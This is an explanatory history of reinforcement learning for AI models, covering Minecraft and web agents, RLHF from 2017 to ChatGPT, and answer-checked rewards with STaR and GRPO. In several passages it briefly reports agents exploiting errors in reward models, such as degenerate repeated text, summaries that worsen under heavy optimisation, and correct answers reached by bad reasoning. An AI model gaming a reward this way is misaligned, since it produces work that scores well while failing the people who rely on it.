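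Minecraft shows why a prior matters. To collect one wooden log, a player already facing a tree has to hold down the attack button for 60 consecutive actions, or three seconds. A policy that attacks with probability 0.5 at each step will manage this once in about 10^18 attempts, so it will in practice never receive the reward. If imitation raises the probability to 0.95, the chance becomes 0.95^60, or about one in 22, and the policy will receive the same reward regularly.

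Baker and colleagues gave agents ten minutes to obtain a diamond pickaxe, which takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes as a rule. The reward covered each item along the way, starting with logs. They compared several starting points, each with up to about 1.3 million episodes of reinforcement learning:

- From random weights, the agent earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. It sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves.
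- From the policy pretrained on video, it learned every step up to mining iron ore and making a furnace, but could not smelt the iron.
- From a pretrained policy with extra imitation of videos of the early game, it made an iron pickaxe in over 80 per cent of episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent. Human players with the same goal managed 57 and 12 per cent.

As in AlphaStar, starting from a pretrained policy was not enough. When the team removed the penalty for departing from that policy, progress stopped after about 100,000 episodes, with the agent still making planks and crafting tables. This was probably because the agent was losing skills it would need later while it practised the earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

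Both projects support the view that reinforcement learning can fail without a prior on tasks that it handles well with one. They provide less evidence about generality. AlphaStar's prior came from StarCraft and was useful only there. The Minecraft policy could not even take requests, because it acted on what it had seen and had no input for instructions.

### A second attempt at the web tasks

The World of Bits tasks offer a more direct test, because researchers tried them repeatedly with different priors. Shi and colleagues collected 17 hours of human demonstrations, but a policy that only imitated these solved just 5 per cent more tasks than random behaviour. The underlying problem, as *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) described it, was that one mistake can ruin a whole sequence of actions, and an agent that never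 finds a successful sequence stops learning. Researchers responded with specialised methods, such as restricting the actions an agent could try at each step.

In *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers*, Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind kept the original method of imitation plus reinforcement learning and changed mainly the amount of data. They paid 77 people to record 2.4 million demonstrations, about 6,300 hours, on an enlarged set of 104 tasks called MiniWoB++. The resulting agent matched the average human score but failed completely on two tasks, one of which was to find and delete a file by typing commands. About six hours of demonstrations, a thousandth of the data, gave no significant gain over reinforcement learning alone.

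This agent had no language pretraining, so the prior did not have to come from language. Training on all the tasks together also worked much better than training a separate agent on each, so some skill did transfer between them. But learning the prior required roughly 23,000 demonstrations per task, and the prior covered only simple web pages.

A year later, *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (2023) reported better results on MiniWoB++ than the earlier imitation and reinforcement learning methods, with a handful of demonstrations per task. A version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, proposed actions, criticised its own output and revised it, without further training or a reward function for the tasks. The comparison slightly favours the language model, since its pretraining had used far more data than any set of demonstrations. But nobody had to collect that data for these tasks,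 and the same model could do many other things.

Andrej Karpathy, who worked on World of Bits at OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025) that the project had come "way too early". An agent that presses keys and clicks at random finds rewards too rarely to learn from them. Karpathy now thinks the field's years of reinforcement learning on games were "a misstep" and that researchers had to build the language model first.

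### Algorithm, environment and prior

Shunyu Yao, a researcher known for work on language model agents, drew a general argument from this history in the 2025 essay *The Second Half*. Yao divides reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment and the prior. For decades, researchers concentrated on algorithms, treated the environment as given and usually started from random weights. OpenAI then turned to environments with Universe and World of Bits, but never came close to solving web navigation. Yao says these efforts lacked the commonsense knowledge that language pretraining provides. Yao argues that once a model has this knowledge, the algorithm may be the least important of the three, so the field had its priorities backwards.

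Around 2019, Yao trained GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model, to play text adventure games. The resulting agent, CALM, had a language prior, but it still needed millions of steps of reinforcement learning to improve at a single game, and what it learned did not transfer to new ones. Yao argues that this was because CALM could only issue game commands, whereas a person can also stop and think, and that the language prior became general once agents could reason in words before acting. That may be right, but GPT-2 was also much weaker than later models, so we can't tell from CALM whether the lack of reasoning or the weaker model mattered more.

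The ranking is hard to test because the value of each part depends on the others. Baker and colleagues had a strong prior but still got stuck without the penalty, which is part of the algorithm. Humphreys and colleagues found that imitation and reinforcement learning together did far better than either alone. The evidence does support the narrower claim that the prior was the part most lacking on these tasks.

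### XLand and Gato

DeepMind also tried to make agents more general by training them on many generated games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes XLand, a three-dimensional environment in which a program generates the terrain, objects and goals. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere or to stay out of an opponent's sight. The agents started from random weights and played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. They then earned at least some reward in nearly all the new games that a human could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag.

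XLand shows that enough variety can produce transfer without any human data, which is roughly what OpenAI had hoped for from Universe. But the transfer was limited to new combinations of familiar parts, because goals were written in a formal code made from a small set of relations between objects and players. An agent trained only in XLand could not have learned about real-world things such as invoices.

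*A Generalist Agent* (Reed et al., 2022) introduced Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Gato learned by imitation, mostly from recordings of other agents, with a smaller share of text and images. It reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 of 604 control tasks. This showed that one set of weights could hold many skills, which earlier work using separate networks for games had not settled. But for most of those tasks, someone first had to train a specialist agent for Gato to copy, and that step had failed on the web.

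### Other explanations

Missing rewards account for part of the failure. Nine-tenths of the Flash games in Universe had no reward function at launch, and writing one for handling an email well is much harder than writing one for a game that displays a score. But a good reward wasn't sufficient on MiniWoB++, where a program scored every task and reinforcement learning still did poorly until it had enough demonstrations. On harder office work, agents without prior knowledge rarely got far enough for the quality of the reward to matter.

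The supply of data helps explain why the useful prior came from language. Text records the writer's choices, since each word is an action that a model can learn to predict. Records of people using computers are much rarer. Baker and colleagues estimated that labelled play on the scale of their web videos would have cost millions of dollars, and they named booking flights and using Photoshop as tasks with no large public dataset of actions. This is compatible with Yao's argument. World of Bits might have turned out differently if a large archive of keystrokes had existed in 2016.

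Language models may also have become useful sooner. A pretrained language model can translate, summarise and write code before any training with rewards, whereas an agent that has mastered Dota 2 can only play Dota 2. Laboratories therefore had good reason to move staff and computers to language models, whether or not training agents from scratch had reached its limit. There seems to be no published experiment in which an agent learned from scratch in varied environments with the budget of a leading language model, so nobody knows how far that approach would have gone. David Silver and Richard Sutton accept that human data made AI systems broader, but argue that the systems lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves as a result.

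## How did human judgement become a reward?

Most tasks outside games have no built-in score. Someone who can tell at a glance whether a robot has done a backflip may not know how to write a formula that scores one. In 2017 a joint team from OpenAI and DeepMind found a practical way to train agents on such judgements, and five years later OpenAI used much the same method to train ChatGPT.

Having a person watch the agent and assign every reward would have been far too slow. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a second network, known as a reward model, to predict people's judgements and used its predictions as the reward.

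### Learning a reward from pairs of clips

The agent acts at random at first. From time to time, the program shows a person two video clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls them a tie, or says they can't tell, in which case the program discards the pair. Meanwhile, the reward model trains on all the comparisons so far, and the agent trains on the rewards that model predicts. The team asked for comparisons rather than scores because people were more consistent when comparing clips.

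To turn choices into numbers, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. The reward model predicts a reward for each moment of a clip, and these add up to a score for the whole clip. If two clips have scores $R_1$ and $R_2$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If the first clip scores 2.0 and the second scores 1.0, the chance that the person prefers the first is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73 per cent. As with Elo ratings, only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability.

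The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. If the person picks the clip with a score of 2.0, the loss is 0.31. If they pick the other clip, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the scores closer together or reverses their order.

People also make mistakes. If two clips' scores differed by 10, the formula alone would give the lower-scoring clip almost no chance of being chosen, and one careless click on that clip would produce a loss of about 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which limits the loss from any single comparison to about 3.

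After that, the agent can learn with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The team chose policy gradient methods because they cope better with a reward that changes, as this one does while the reward model learns. They also had to remove clues about the task from the environments. Some of the robot simulations normally end when the robot falls over, and the agent could learn from that even without seeing a reward.

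### Results on robots and Atari games

The first tests used tasks that already had a reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to measure the results. On eight simulated robot tasks, an agent trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true reward. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so 700 took less than an hour. On one task, a walking robot called Ant, human comparisons worked better than the same number generated by a program from the true reward, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. However, each result with human feedback came from a single run, and robot results at the time could vary a lot with the random seed.

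The Atari games were harder. The team collected 5,500 human comparisons for each of the seven games from Mnih and colleagues' 2013 paper. In Enduro, the agent beat a standard policy gradient algorithm trained on the game's real score. An agent acting at random rarely passes another car, but people tended to favour any progress towards passing one, which gave the agent something to learn from.

In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In Breakout, even with error-free comparisons generated from the game's score, the agent reached only about 20 points, or 50 with more comparisons, while DQN had averaged 168 in 2013. In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) said that the system "failed to work at all" on these two games.

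The backflip was a better test of the method's purpose, because the simulator had no reward for it. A one-legged robot needed about 900 comparisons to learn to do repeated backflips and land upright. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), this took less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and thought the resulting motion much less elegant.

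"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) also used 1,300 human comparisons to train an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars, although the game's own score rewards passing them. People could change the agent's task without changing the game or writing any code.

People had to look at only about 0.1 per cent of what the agents did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. Human judgement had become cheap enough to use, at least for tasks a contractor could judge in a few seconds.

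### Adding demonstrations

Comparisons are of little use if the agent never does anything worth preferring. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that agents made no progress from comparisons alone on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that require a lot of exploration. So they first trained the agent to imitate recordings of an expert player, then used up to 6,800 comparisons. AlphaStar later combined imitation and reinforcement learning in a similar way.

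The combination beat imitation alone on seven of nine games. It also beat the human expert at Pong and Enduro, which imitation alone cannot be expected to do, though the Enduro expert was not especially good.

In most of these experiments, a program generated the comparisons from the game's score. Agents trained on real people's comparisons did about as well in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. People tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a useful direction. They meant to encourage exploration, but the resulting reward models trapped the agent in repetitive, useless behaviour. People also had to keep comparing clips throughout training, because agents trained on a frozen reward model learned to exploit its errors.

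### Automatic scores for text

Reinforcement learning on text is older than this work, but its rewards usually came from automatic scores. The best known are BLEU, for translations, and ROUGE, for summaries. Both measure how many words or short sequences of words a text shares with a reference written by a person. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) used one of these scores as the reward at the end of each output when training a model to write text.

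One version, ROUGE-2, measures the share of adjacent word pairs in the reference summary that also occur in the output. The reference summary "the plane is stuck in China", for example, has five pairs. The summary "bad weather has grounded the plane in China" contains two of them and scores 0.4. The unfinished sentence "the plane is stuck in" contains four and scores 0.8.

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), the model trained purely by reinforcement learning on ROUGE scored highest on two versions of the measure, but human readers found its summaries the least readable of those compared. The summaries often ended in short, cut-off sentences. Combining the ROUGE reward with ordinary training on human summaries fixed the problem. ROUGE was as easy to compute as an Atari score, but it was a poor measure of what readers thought of a summary.

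### Human preferences and GPT-2

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method of Christiano and colleagues to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In two of the tasks, the model continued a book excerpt for 24 tokens. The continuation had to be happy in one task and vividly descriptive in the other. Labellers saw four continuations and chose the best. The reward model was a copy of the language model with a new final layer that output a single number, so it also started with what GPT-2 had learned about language. Its loss function extended the Bradley-Terry formula from two options to four.

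The policy then trained with PPO, but the reward model's score was not enough by itself. In a test without any further constraint, the policy ended up writing strings such as "easily easily easily". Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the policy in training, $\rho$ the model it started as, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a reply with a score of 2.0 and a log-ratio of 5 gets a reward of 2.0 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.5. A reply with a score of 1.8 and a log-ratio of 1 gets a reward of 1.7, so training would favour it despite its lower score.

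A log-ratio of 5 means that the reply has become about 150 times as probable as it was at the start. A 40-token reply reaches that ratio if each token becomes only about 13 per cent more probable. The log-ratio averaged over the policy's own replies is the KL divergence, so this deduction is called a KL penalty.

Ziegler and colleagues give three purposes for the penalty on departing from the original model. First, it keeps the policy's replies varied, because a policy that always wrote the same thing would make that reply far more probable than it was under the original model and incur a large penalty. Second, it keeps the policy's text similar to the text the reward model was trained on, since the reward model's scores may be unreliable on other text. Third, it was part of the task itself in the two style tasks. Labellers judged only how happy or descriptive the text was, and the penalty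 was meant to keep it coherent and on topic.

AlphaStar and the Minecraft agent used similar penalties to preserve what they had learned from human play. With a reward model, staying close to the starting point also matters because the reward becomes unreliable further away.

The policy with the highest possible penalised reward has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

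Suppose the starting model finds two replies equally probable, and their scores differ by 0.2. The best policy makes the higher-scoring reply about 7.4 times as probable as the other when $\beta$ is 0.1, but only about 1.2 times as probable when $\beta$ is 1. A reply that has zero probability under the starting model stays at zero whatever its score. A later method, direct preference optimization, uses this formula to train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

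The style tasks needed very little human data. After 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the trained model to the original model 88 per cent of the time for happy text and 86 per cent for descriptive text. Collecting 20,000 comparisons brought no clear improvement. Christiano and colleagues had used about 5,000 for a single Atari game, with mixed results. Pretraining probably explains the difference, since GPT-2 could already write happy sentences and only had to write them more often.

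Summarising was more difficult. Trained with 60,000 human labels on each of two datasets, the models learned to copy whole sentences from the original, 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news articles. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people 96 per cent of the time for Reddit and 84 per cent for news. But they liked the models' summaries slightly less than those from a program that simply copied the first three sentences, which makes the result less impressive.

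The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccurate summaries but did not mention copying. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were checking for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. Copying did make the summaries more truthful. The researchers judged 29 of 30 news summaries from the copying model accurate, compared with 19 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries. But they had wanted a model that could summarise in its own words, and their labelling process rewarded copying instead.

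### Better comparisons for summaries

A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used larger models and put much more work into labelling. Ziegler and colleagues had collected summary labels while the policy was training, which left little time to catch poor work. Stiennon and colleagues sent out comparisons in large batches, gave labellers detailed instructions and feedback, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labellers then agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

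The team collected 64,832 comparisons, each between two summaries of a Reddit post. For a post $x$, a preferred summary $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the reward model's loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

averaged over all the comparisons. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, since $\sigma(2.0 - 1.0)$ is 0.73. The reward model now scores the whole summary at once, whereas for Atari and the robots it had predicted a reward at every step.

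Stiennon and colleagues measured how often labellers preferred a model's summary of a Reddit post to the one the post's author had written. Labellers preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries. The feedback models also produced good summaries of news articles, despite being fine-tuned only on Reddit posts.

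Some of the improvement came from writing longer summaries. Length explained about a third of the advantage that a larger model, with 6.7 billion weights, had over training by imitation. Labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones about 65 per cent of the time after a correction for length.

The reward model predicted labellers' preferences better than ROUGE did. When labellers compared two summaries from models trained by imitation, ROUGE matched their choice about 57 per cent of the time. For summaries from models trained on human feedback, ROUGE fell to about 50 per cent, no better than chance, while the reward models matched labellers' choices 62 per cent of the time. When someone had swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97 per cent of the time.

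The reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When a labeller had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the new version higher 63 per cent of the time, whereas people preferred it 76 per cent of the time. Training the summariser too hard to raise its reward score also eventually made the summaries worse.

Stiennon and colleagues' labellers spent thousands of hours choosing between summaries, while the imitation models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts. If the labellers had spent those hours writing excellent summaries, the imitation model might have been much better, but the researchers could not afford to test this. The experiment shows that human feedback improved on the available examples, but not whether comparisons are a better use of a labeller's time than demonstrations.

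### InstructGPT

Each of these reward models covered one narrow task. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a single reward model for almost anything OpenAI's customers might ask. Most of their prompts came from people trying out earlier models through OpenAI's website. About 46 per cent of the prompts were requests to generate text, such as a story, 12 per cent were open questions, and 11 per cent were requests for ideas. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and judge replies.

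Training had three stages:

1. Contractors wrote good replies to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' replies to each prompt, from best to worst. The team trained a reward model with 6 billion weights on these rankings, which covered 33,000 prompts.
3. The fine-tuned model wrote replies to 31,000 prompts, and PPO trained it on the reward model's scores, with a KL penalty for moving away from the model produced by the first stage. This stage used no new human labels.

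Ranking saves labour, because a ranking of four replies contains six comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36. But comparisons from the same prompt overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after one pass. They solved this by processing each prompt's comparisons together and averaging the loss over them.

Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Increasing the KL penalty did not fully restore these abilities and considerably reduced the reward. What worked better was to mix in some ordinary pretraining, so that the full objective became

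$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretrain}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

where $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the model from the first stage and $\gamma$ sets how much pretraining to include (it is not the discount here). The last term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. It removed most of the losses without making labellers like the replies any less.

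In the best-known result, labellers preferred replies from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. Labellers who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences.

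The small model did not necessarily have more knowledge than GPT-3, which often continued a request instead of answering it. Given a request in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 replied with more story assignments, while the large InstructGPT model wrote the story. More than 96 per cent of the fine-tuning data was in English, so the ability to write French must have come almost entirely from pretraining, and training with feedback made such abilities much easier to use.

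Only part of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. A model trained to imitate the contractors' replies was already better than GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, and PPO improved it further.

The training also took little computing power. The reinforcement learning stage for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3 and about 770 for OpenAI Five. A company that already had a large language model could make it far more useful with less than 2 per cent of the computing used to pretrain it.

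### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. OpenAI (2022) said it used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with some changes to the data. Human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They also talked to the chatbot and ranked alternative versions of its messages. OpenAI repeated the cycle of reward modelling and PPO several times.

MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) cites estimates that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in January, two months after its launch. For most of the InstructGPT project, OpenAI had admitted users from a waiting list. ChatGPT was free, had a simple chat window and used a newer base model, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does not fully explain its popularity. But ChatGPT showed a very large audience what a model trained with RLHF could do,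 and the method soon became a normal part of building a chatbot.

### A fallible reward and a one-reply episode

An Atari emulator always reports the correct score, though that score may be a poor measure of what someone wants. A reward model can also get the score itself wrong. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had been trained on 72 per cent of the time, and those of other labellers 70 per cent of the time. The labellers agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time, so much of the error reflected real disagreement between people, which a single score per reply cannot represent.

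The reward also depended on who was judging. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, who were following instructions written by OpenAI. To save money, the team usually had only one person judge each comparison. (Later projects replaced some of this labour with judgements from AI models.)

Small decisions about labelling could affect how the finished model behaved. InstructGPT's response to a question about what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin was that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this hedging came partly from telling labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims. Similarly, OpenAI attributed some of ChatGPT's wordiness to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.

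Episodes had become much simpler. OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions in a game of Dota 2, and its opponents reacted to them. InstructGPT's environment presented a prompt, scored one reply and ended the episode. The model still chose hundreds of tokens, but nothing outside its own text changed in response.

Treating each reply as a complete episode made training easier, since there was no long game to simulate. It also meant the reward reflected only how a reply looked to a judge at that moment, not what happened after the user acted on it. A clarifying question, for instance, is useful mostly because it leads to a better answer later, but the episode ended before that answer. That may be one reason why, as OpenAI noted, ChatGPT usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant instead of asking.

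OpenAI said that false but plausible answers were hard to eliminate partly because there was "currently no source of truth" during ChatGPT's reinforcement learning. If a labeller compares two solutions to a difficult maths problem and prefers the wrong one because it is better written, the reward model learns to score the wrong solution higher.

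## How did checkable answers become the reward for reasoning models?

A program can grade a solution by comparing its last line with a stored correct answer and returning 1 or 0, however well the solution reads. Researchers already had such answers for thousands of maths problems in 2021, but at first they used them to train a second network or to choose solutions for the model to imitate. By January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that checking the final answer could be the main reward for a model that reasons at length before it replies.

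### A network that checks solutions

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school maths problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Even the largest GPT-3 model did badly on them. One wrong step usually spoiled the rest of a solution, because the model could not go back and correct it.

Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on human solutions, sampled 100 solutions from it for each training problem, and labelled each one by whether its final answer was correct. They trained a second network to predict these labels. On a new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the second network picked the one it rated most likely to be correct. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

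They called the second network a verifier, though the word now usually means a program that checks an output by fixed rules. The network, by contrast, could give a wrong solution a high score. With a model of 6 billion weights, accuracy improved as the number of solutions per problem rose to 400, then started to fall, because a larger pool was more likely to contain one of these highly rated wrong solutions.

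The team used these ratings only to choose among the generator's solutions, not to train it. The experiments also showed that written working mattered, as the smaller model's accuracy fell from 20.6 to 5.2 per cent when the team trained it to give an answer with no working.

### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used the answers to train the model that writes the solutions. Their method repeats a short loop:

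1. Show the model a few worked examples and have it solve a large set of problems, with working.
2. Keep the solutions that reach the correct answer.
3. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on them.
4. Go back to the first step with the fine-tuned model, and stop when accuracy no longer improves.

This looks like imitation, but it is close to a policy gradient. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no baseline. The gradient is then

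$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat{y} = y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\hat{r}, \hat{y} \mid x)\right]$$

where $x$ is the problem, $\hat{r}$ the model's working, $\hat{y}$ its answer and $y$ the correct answer. The first factor is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Multiplying a wrong solution's gradient by 0 has the same effect as leaving that solution out of the training set.

A problem that the model never solves therefore contributes nothing to training. Zelikman and colleagues got around this by including the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, asking the model for working that led to it, and training on that working with the hint removed. On two-digit addition, one round of training with hints raised accuracy from under 1 per cent to 32 per cent.

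The STaR experiments used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. After STaR training, the model reached 10.7 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 5.8 per cent when trained to give answers directly. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, it scored 72.5 per cent, almost matching a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times its size.

The loop works only if the model sometimes succeeds at the start. GPT-2 was too weak to start the loop even on arithmetic. A correct answer also doesn't prove that the reasoning is sound, since a guess on a five-option question is right a fifth of the time. When the researchers sampled more varied solutions, more of the solutions reached the right answer through bad reasoning, and models trained on them did worse.

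### Grading each step

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) measured how often this happens. It compared outcome supervision, which uses only the final answer, with process supervision, which gives feedback on every step. On GSM8K, a DeepMind base model got 23.5 per cent of final answers wrong after training repeatedly on its own correct solutions, and 22.3 per cent wrong after learning to imitate full human solutions.

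But human reviewers found at least one bad step in 19.8 per cent of the first model's solutions with correct final answers, and in 11.4 per cent of the second's. These figures are rough because reviewers often disagreed. If both reviewers had to spot an error, the rates were 7.9 and 4.8 per cent.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, made a larger comparison at OpenAI with models based on GPT-4. The problems came from MATH, a set of competition questions much harder than those in GSM8K. Labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, producing 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions. A network called a process reward model learned to predict whether each step was correct, and multiplying the step probabilities gave the solution's score. Ten steps with a probability of 0.95 each give 0.60, while changing one of them to 0.2 lowers the score to 0.13.

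The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems, choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem. It clearly beat both a reward model trained on final answers and a majority vote among the solutions. On questions from recent science and maths exams, it scored 72.9 per cent, compared with 63.8 per cent for the final-answer model and 61.3 per cent for the majority vote.

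The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the team ran a smaller test in which both learned from the same ones. The large process reward model supplied the labels instead of humans, and step labels still worked better.

Step-by-step grading therefore looked like a promising reward for reasoning. But Lightman and colleagues deliberately did no reinforcement learning, and a network that chooses well among ordinary solutions may give unreliable scores once a policy is trained to raise them. People also had to label the steps, whereas checking a final answer took almost no work.

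### GRPO

PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, trains a value function alongside the policy. For a language model this is normally another network of similar size, which takes a lot of memory. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which does without it. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. For each question, it works like this:

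1. Sample a group of $G$ answers from the current policy.
2. Give each answer a reward.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each one.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are.
5. Use the result as the advantage for every token in that answer, and update the policy with PPO's clipping.

As a formula, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

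Suppose the policy writes eight answers and two are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the two correct answers more probable and those of the other six less probable. Other results give different advantages:

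| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

A correct answer is strongly reinforced when most attempts at the problem fail, and a wrong answer is strongly discouraged when most attempts succeed. STaR, by contrast, gives all correct answers equal weight and ignores the wrong ones.

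The full objective averages the clipped terms over tokens and answers, then subtracts a KL penalty:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\frac{L_{i,t}}{G\,n_i} - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $L_{i,t}$ is PPO's clipped term for token $t$ of that answer, calculated with the advantage $\hat{A}_i$. The KL penalty is a separate term rather than part of the reward, as it was in InstructGPT, so it doesn't affect the comparison between answers.

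*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which describes the company's later reasoning models, gives a further reason to drop the value function. The value function has to predict the final reward from a partial answer, which is especially hard if the model may later notice a mistake and start again. In a test on MATH, PPO with a common default setting did considerably worse than GRPO, but it came close after careful tuning. The case for GRPO is therefore more about saving memory and tuning effort than about higher scores.

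*DeepSeekMath* applied GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on worked solutions, sampling 64 answers to each question. Accuracy rose from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on GSM8K and from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on MATH. The reward still came from a network trained on answers that a rule had marked right or wrong. In a test with a smaller model, rewarding each step worked better than rewarding the whole answer, so DeepSeek's results in February 2024 favoured a learned reward with feedback on every step.

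### Groups that teach nothing

If all eight answers are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the rewards. The standard deviation is also 0, so programs add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.

This is common on hard questions. A policy that solves a question once in 100 attempts will get all eight answers wrong 92 per cent of the time. With 16 answers the figure is 85 per cent, and with 64 it is still 53 per cent. As training goes on, easy questions become useless too, because the policy always gets them right.

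DAPO, a 2025 revision of GRPO, keeps only groups that contain at least one correct and one wrong answer. More of the groups in each update are therefore useful, but this doesn't help with questions the policy never solves. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which used DAPO, describes two more changes to the formula.

One approach is to set separate upper and lower limits for clipping. With the usual limit of 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before clipping stops rewarding the increase, but a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. A higher upper limit gives unlikely tokens more room to grow, and *AgentMath* (2025) explains that these tokens can be critical in complex reasoning. Tighter limits cut off learning for too many tokens, so DeepSeek set the clipping limit $\epsilon$ to 10 when it trained R1, which allowed a probability to rise elevenfold.

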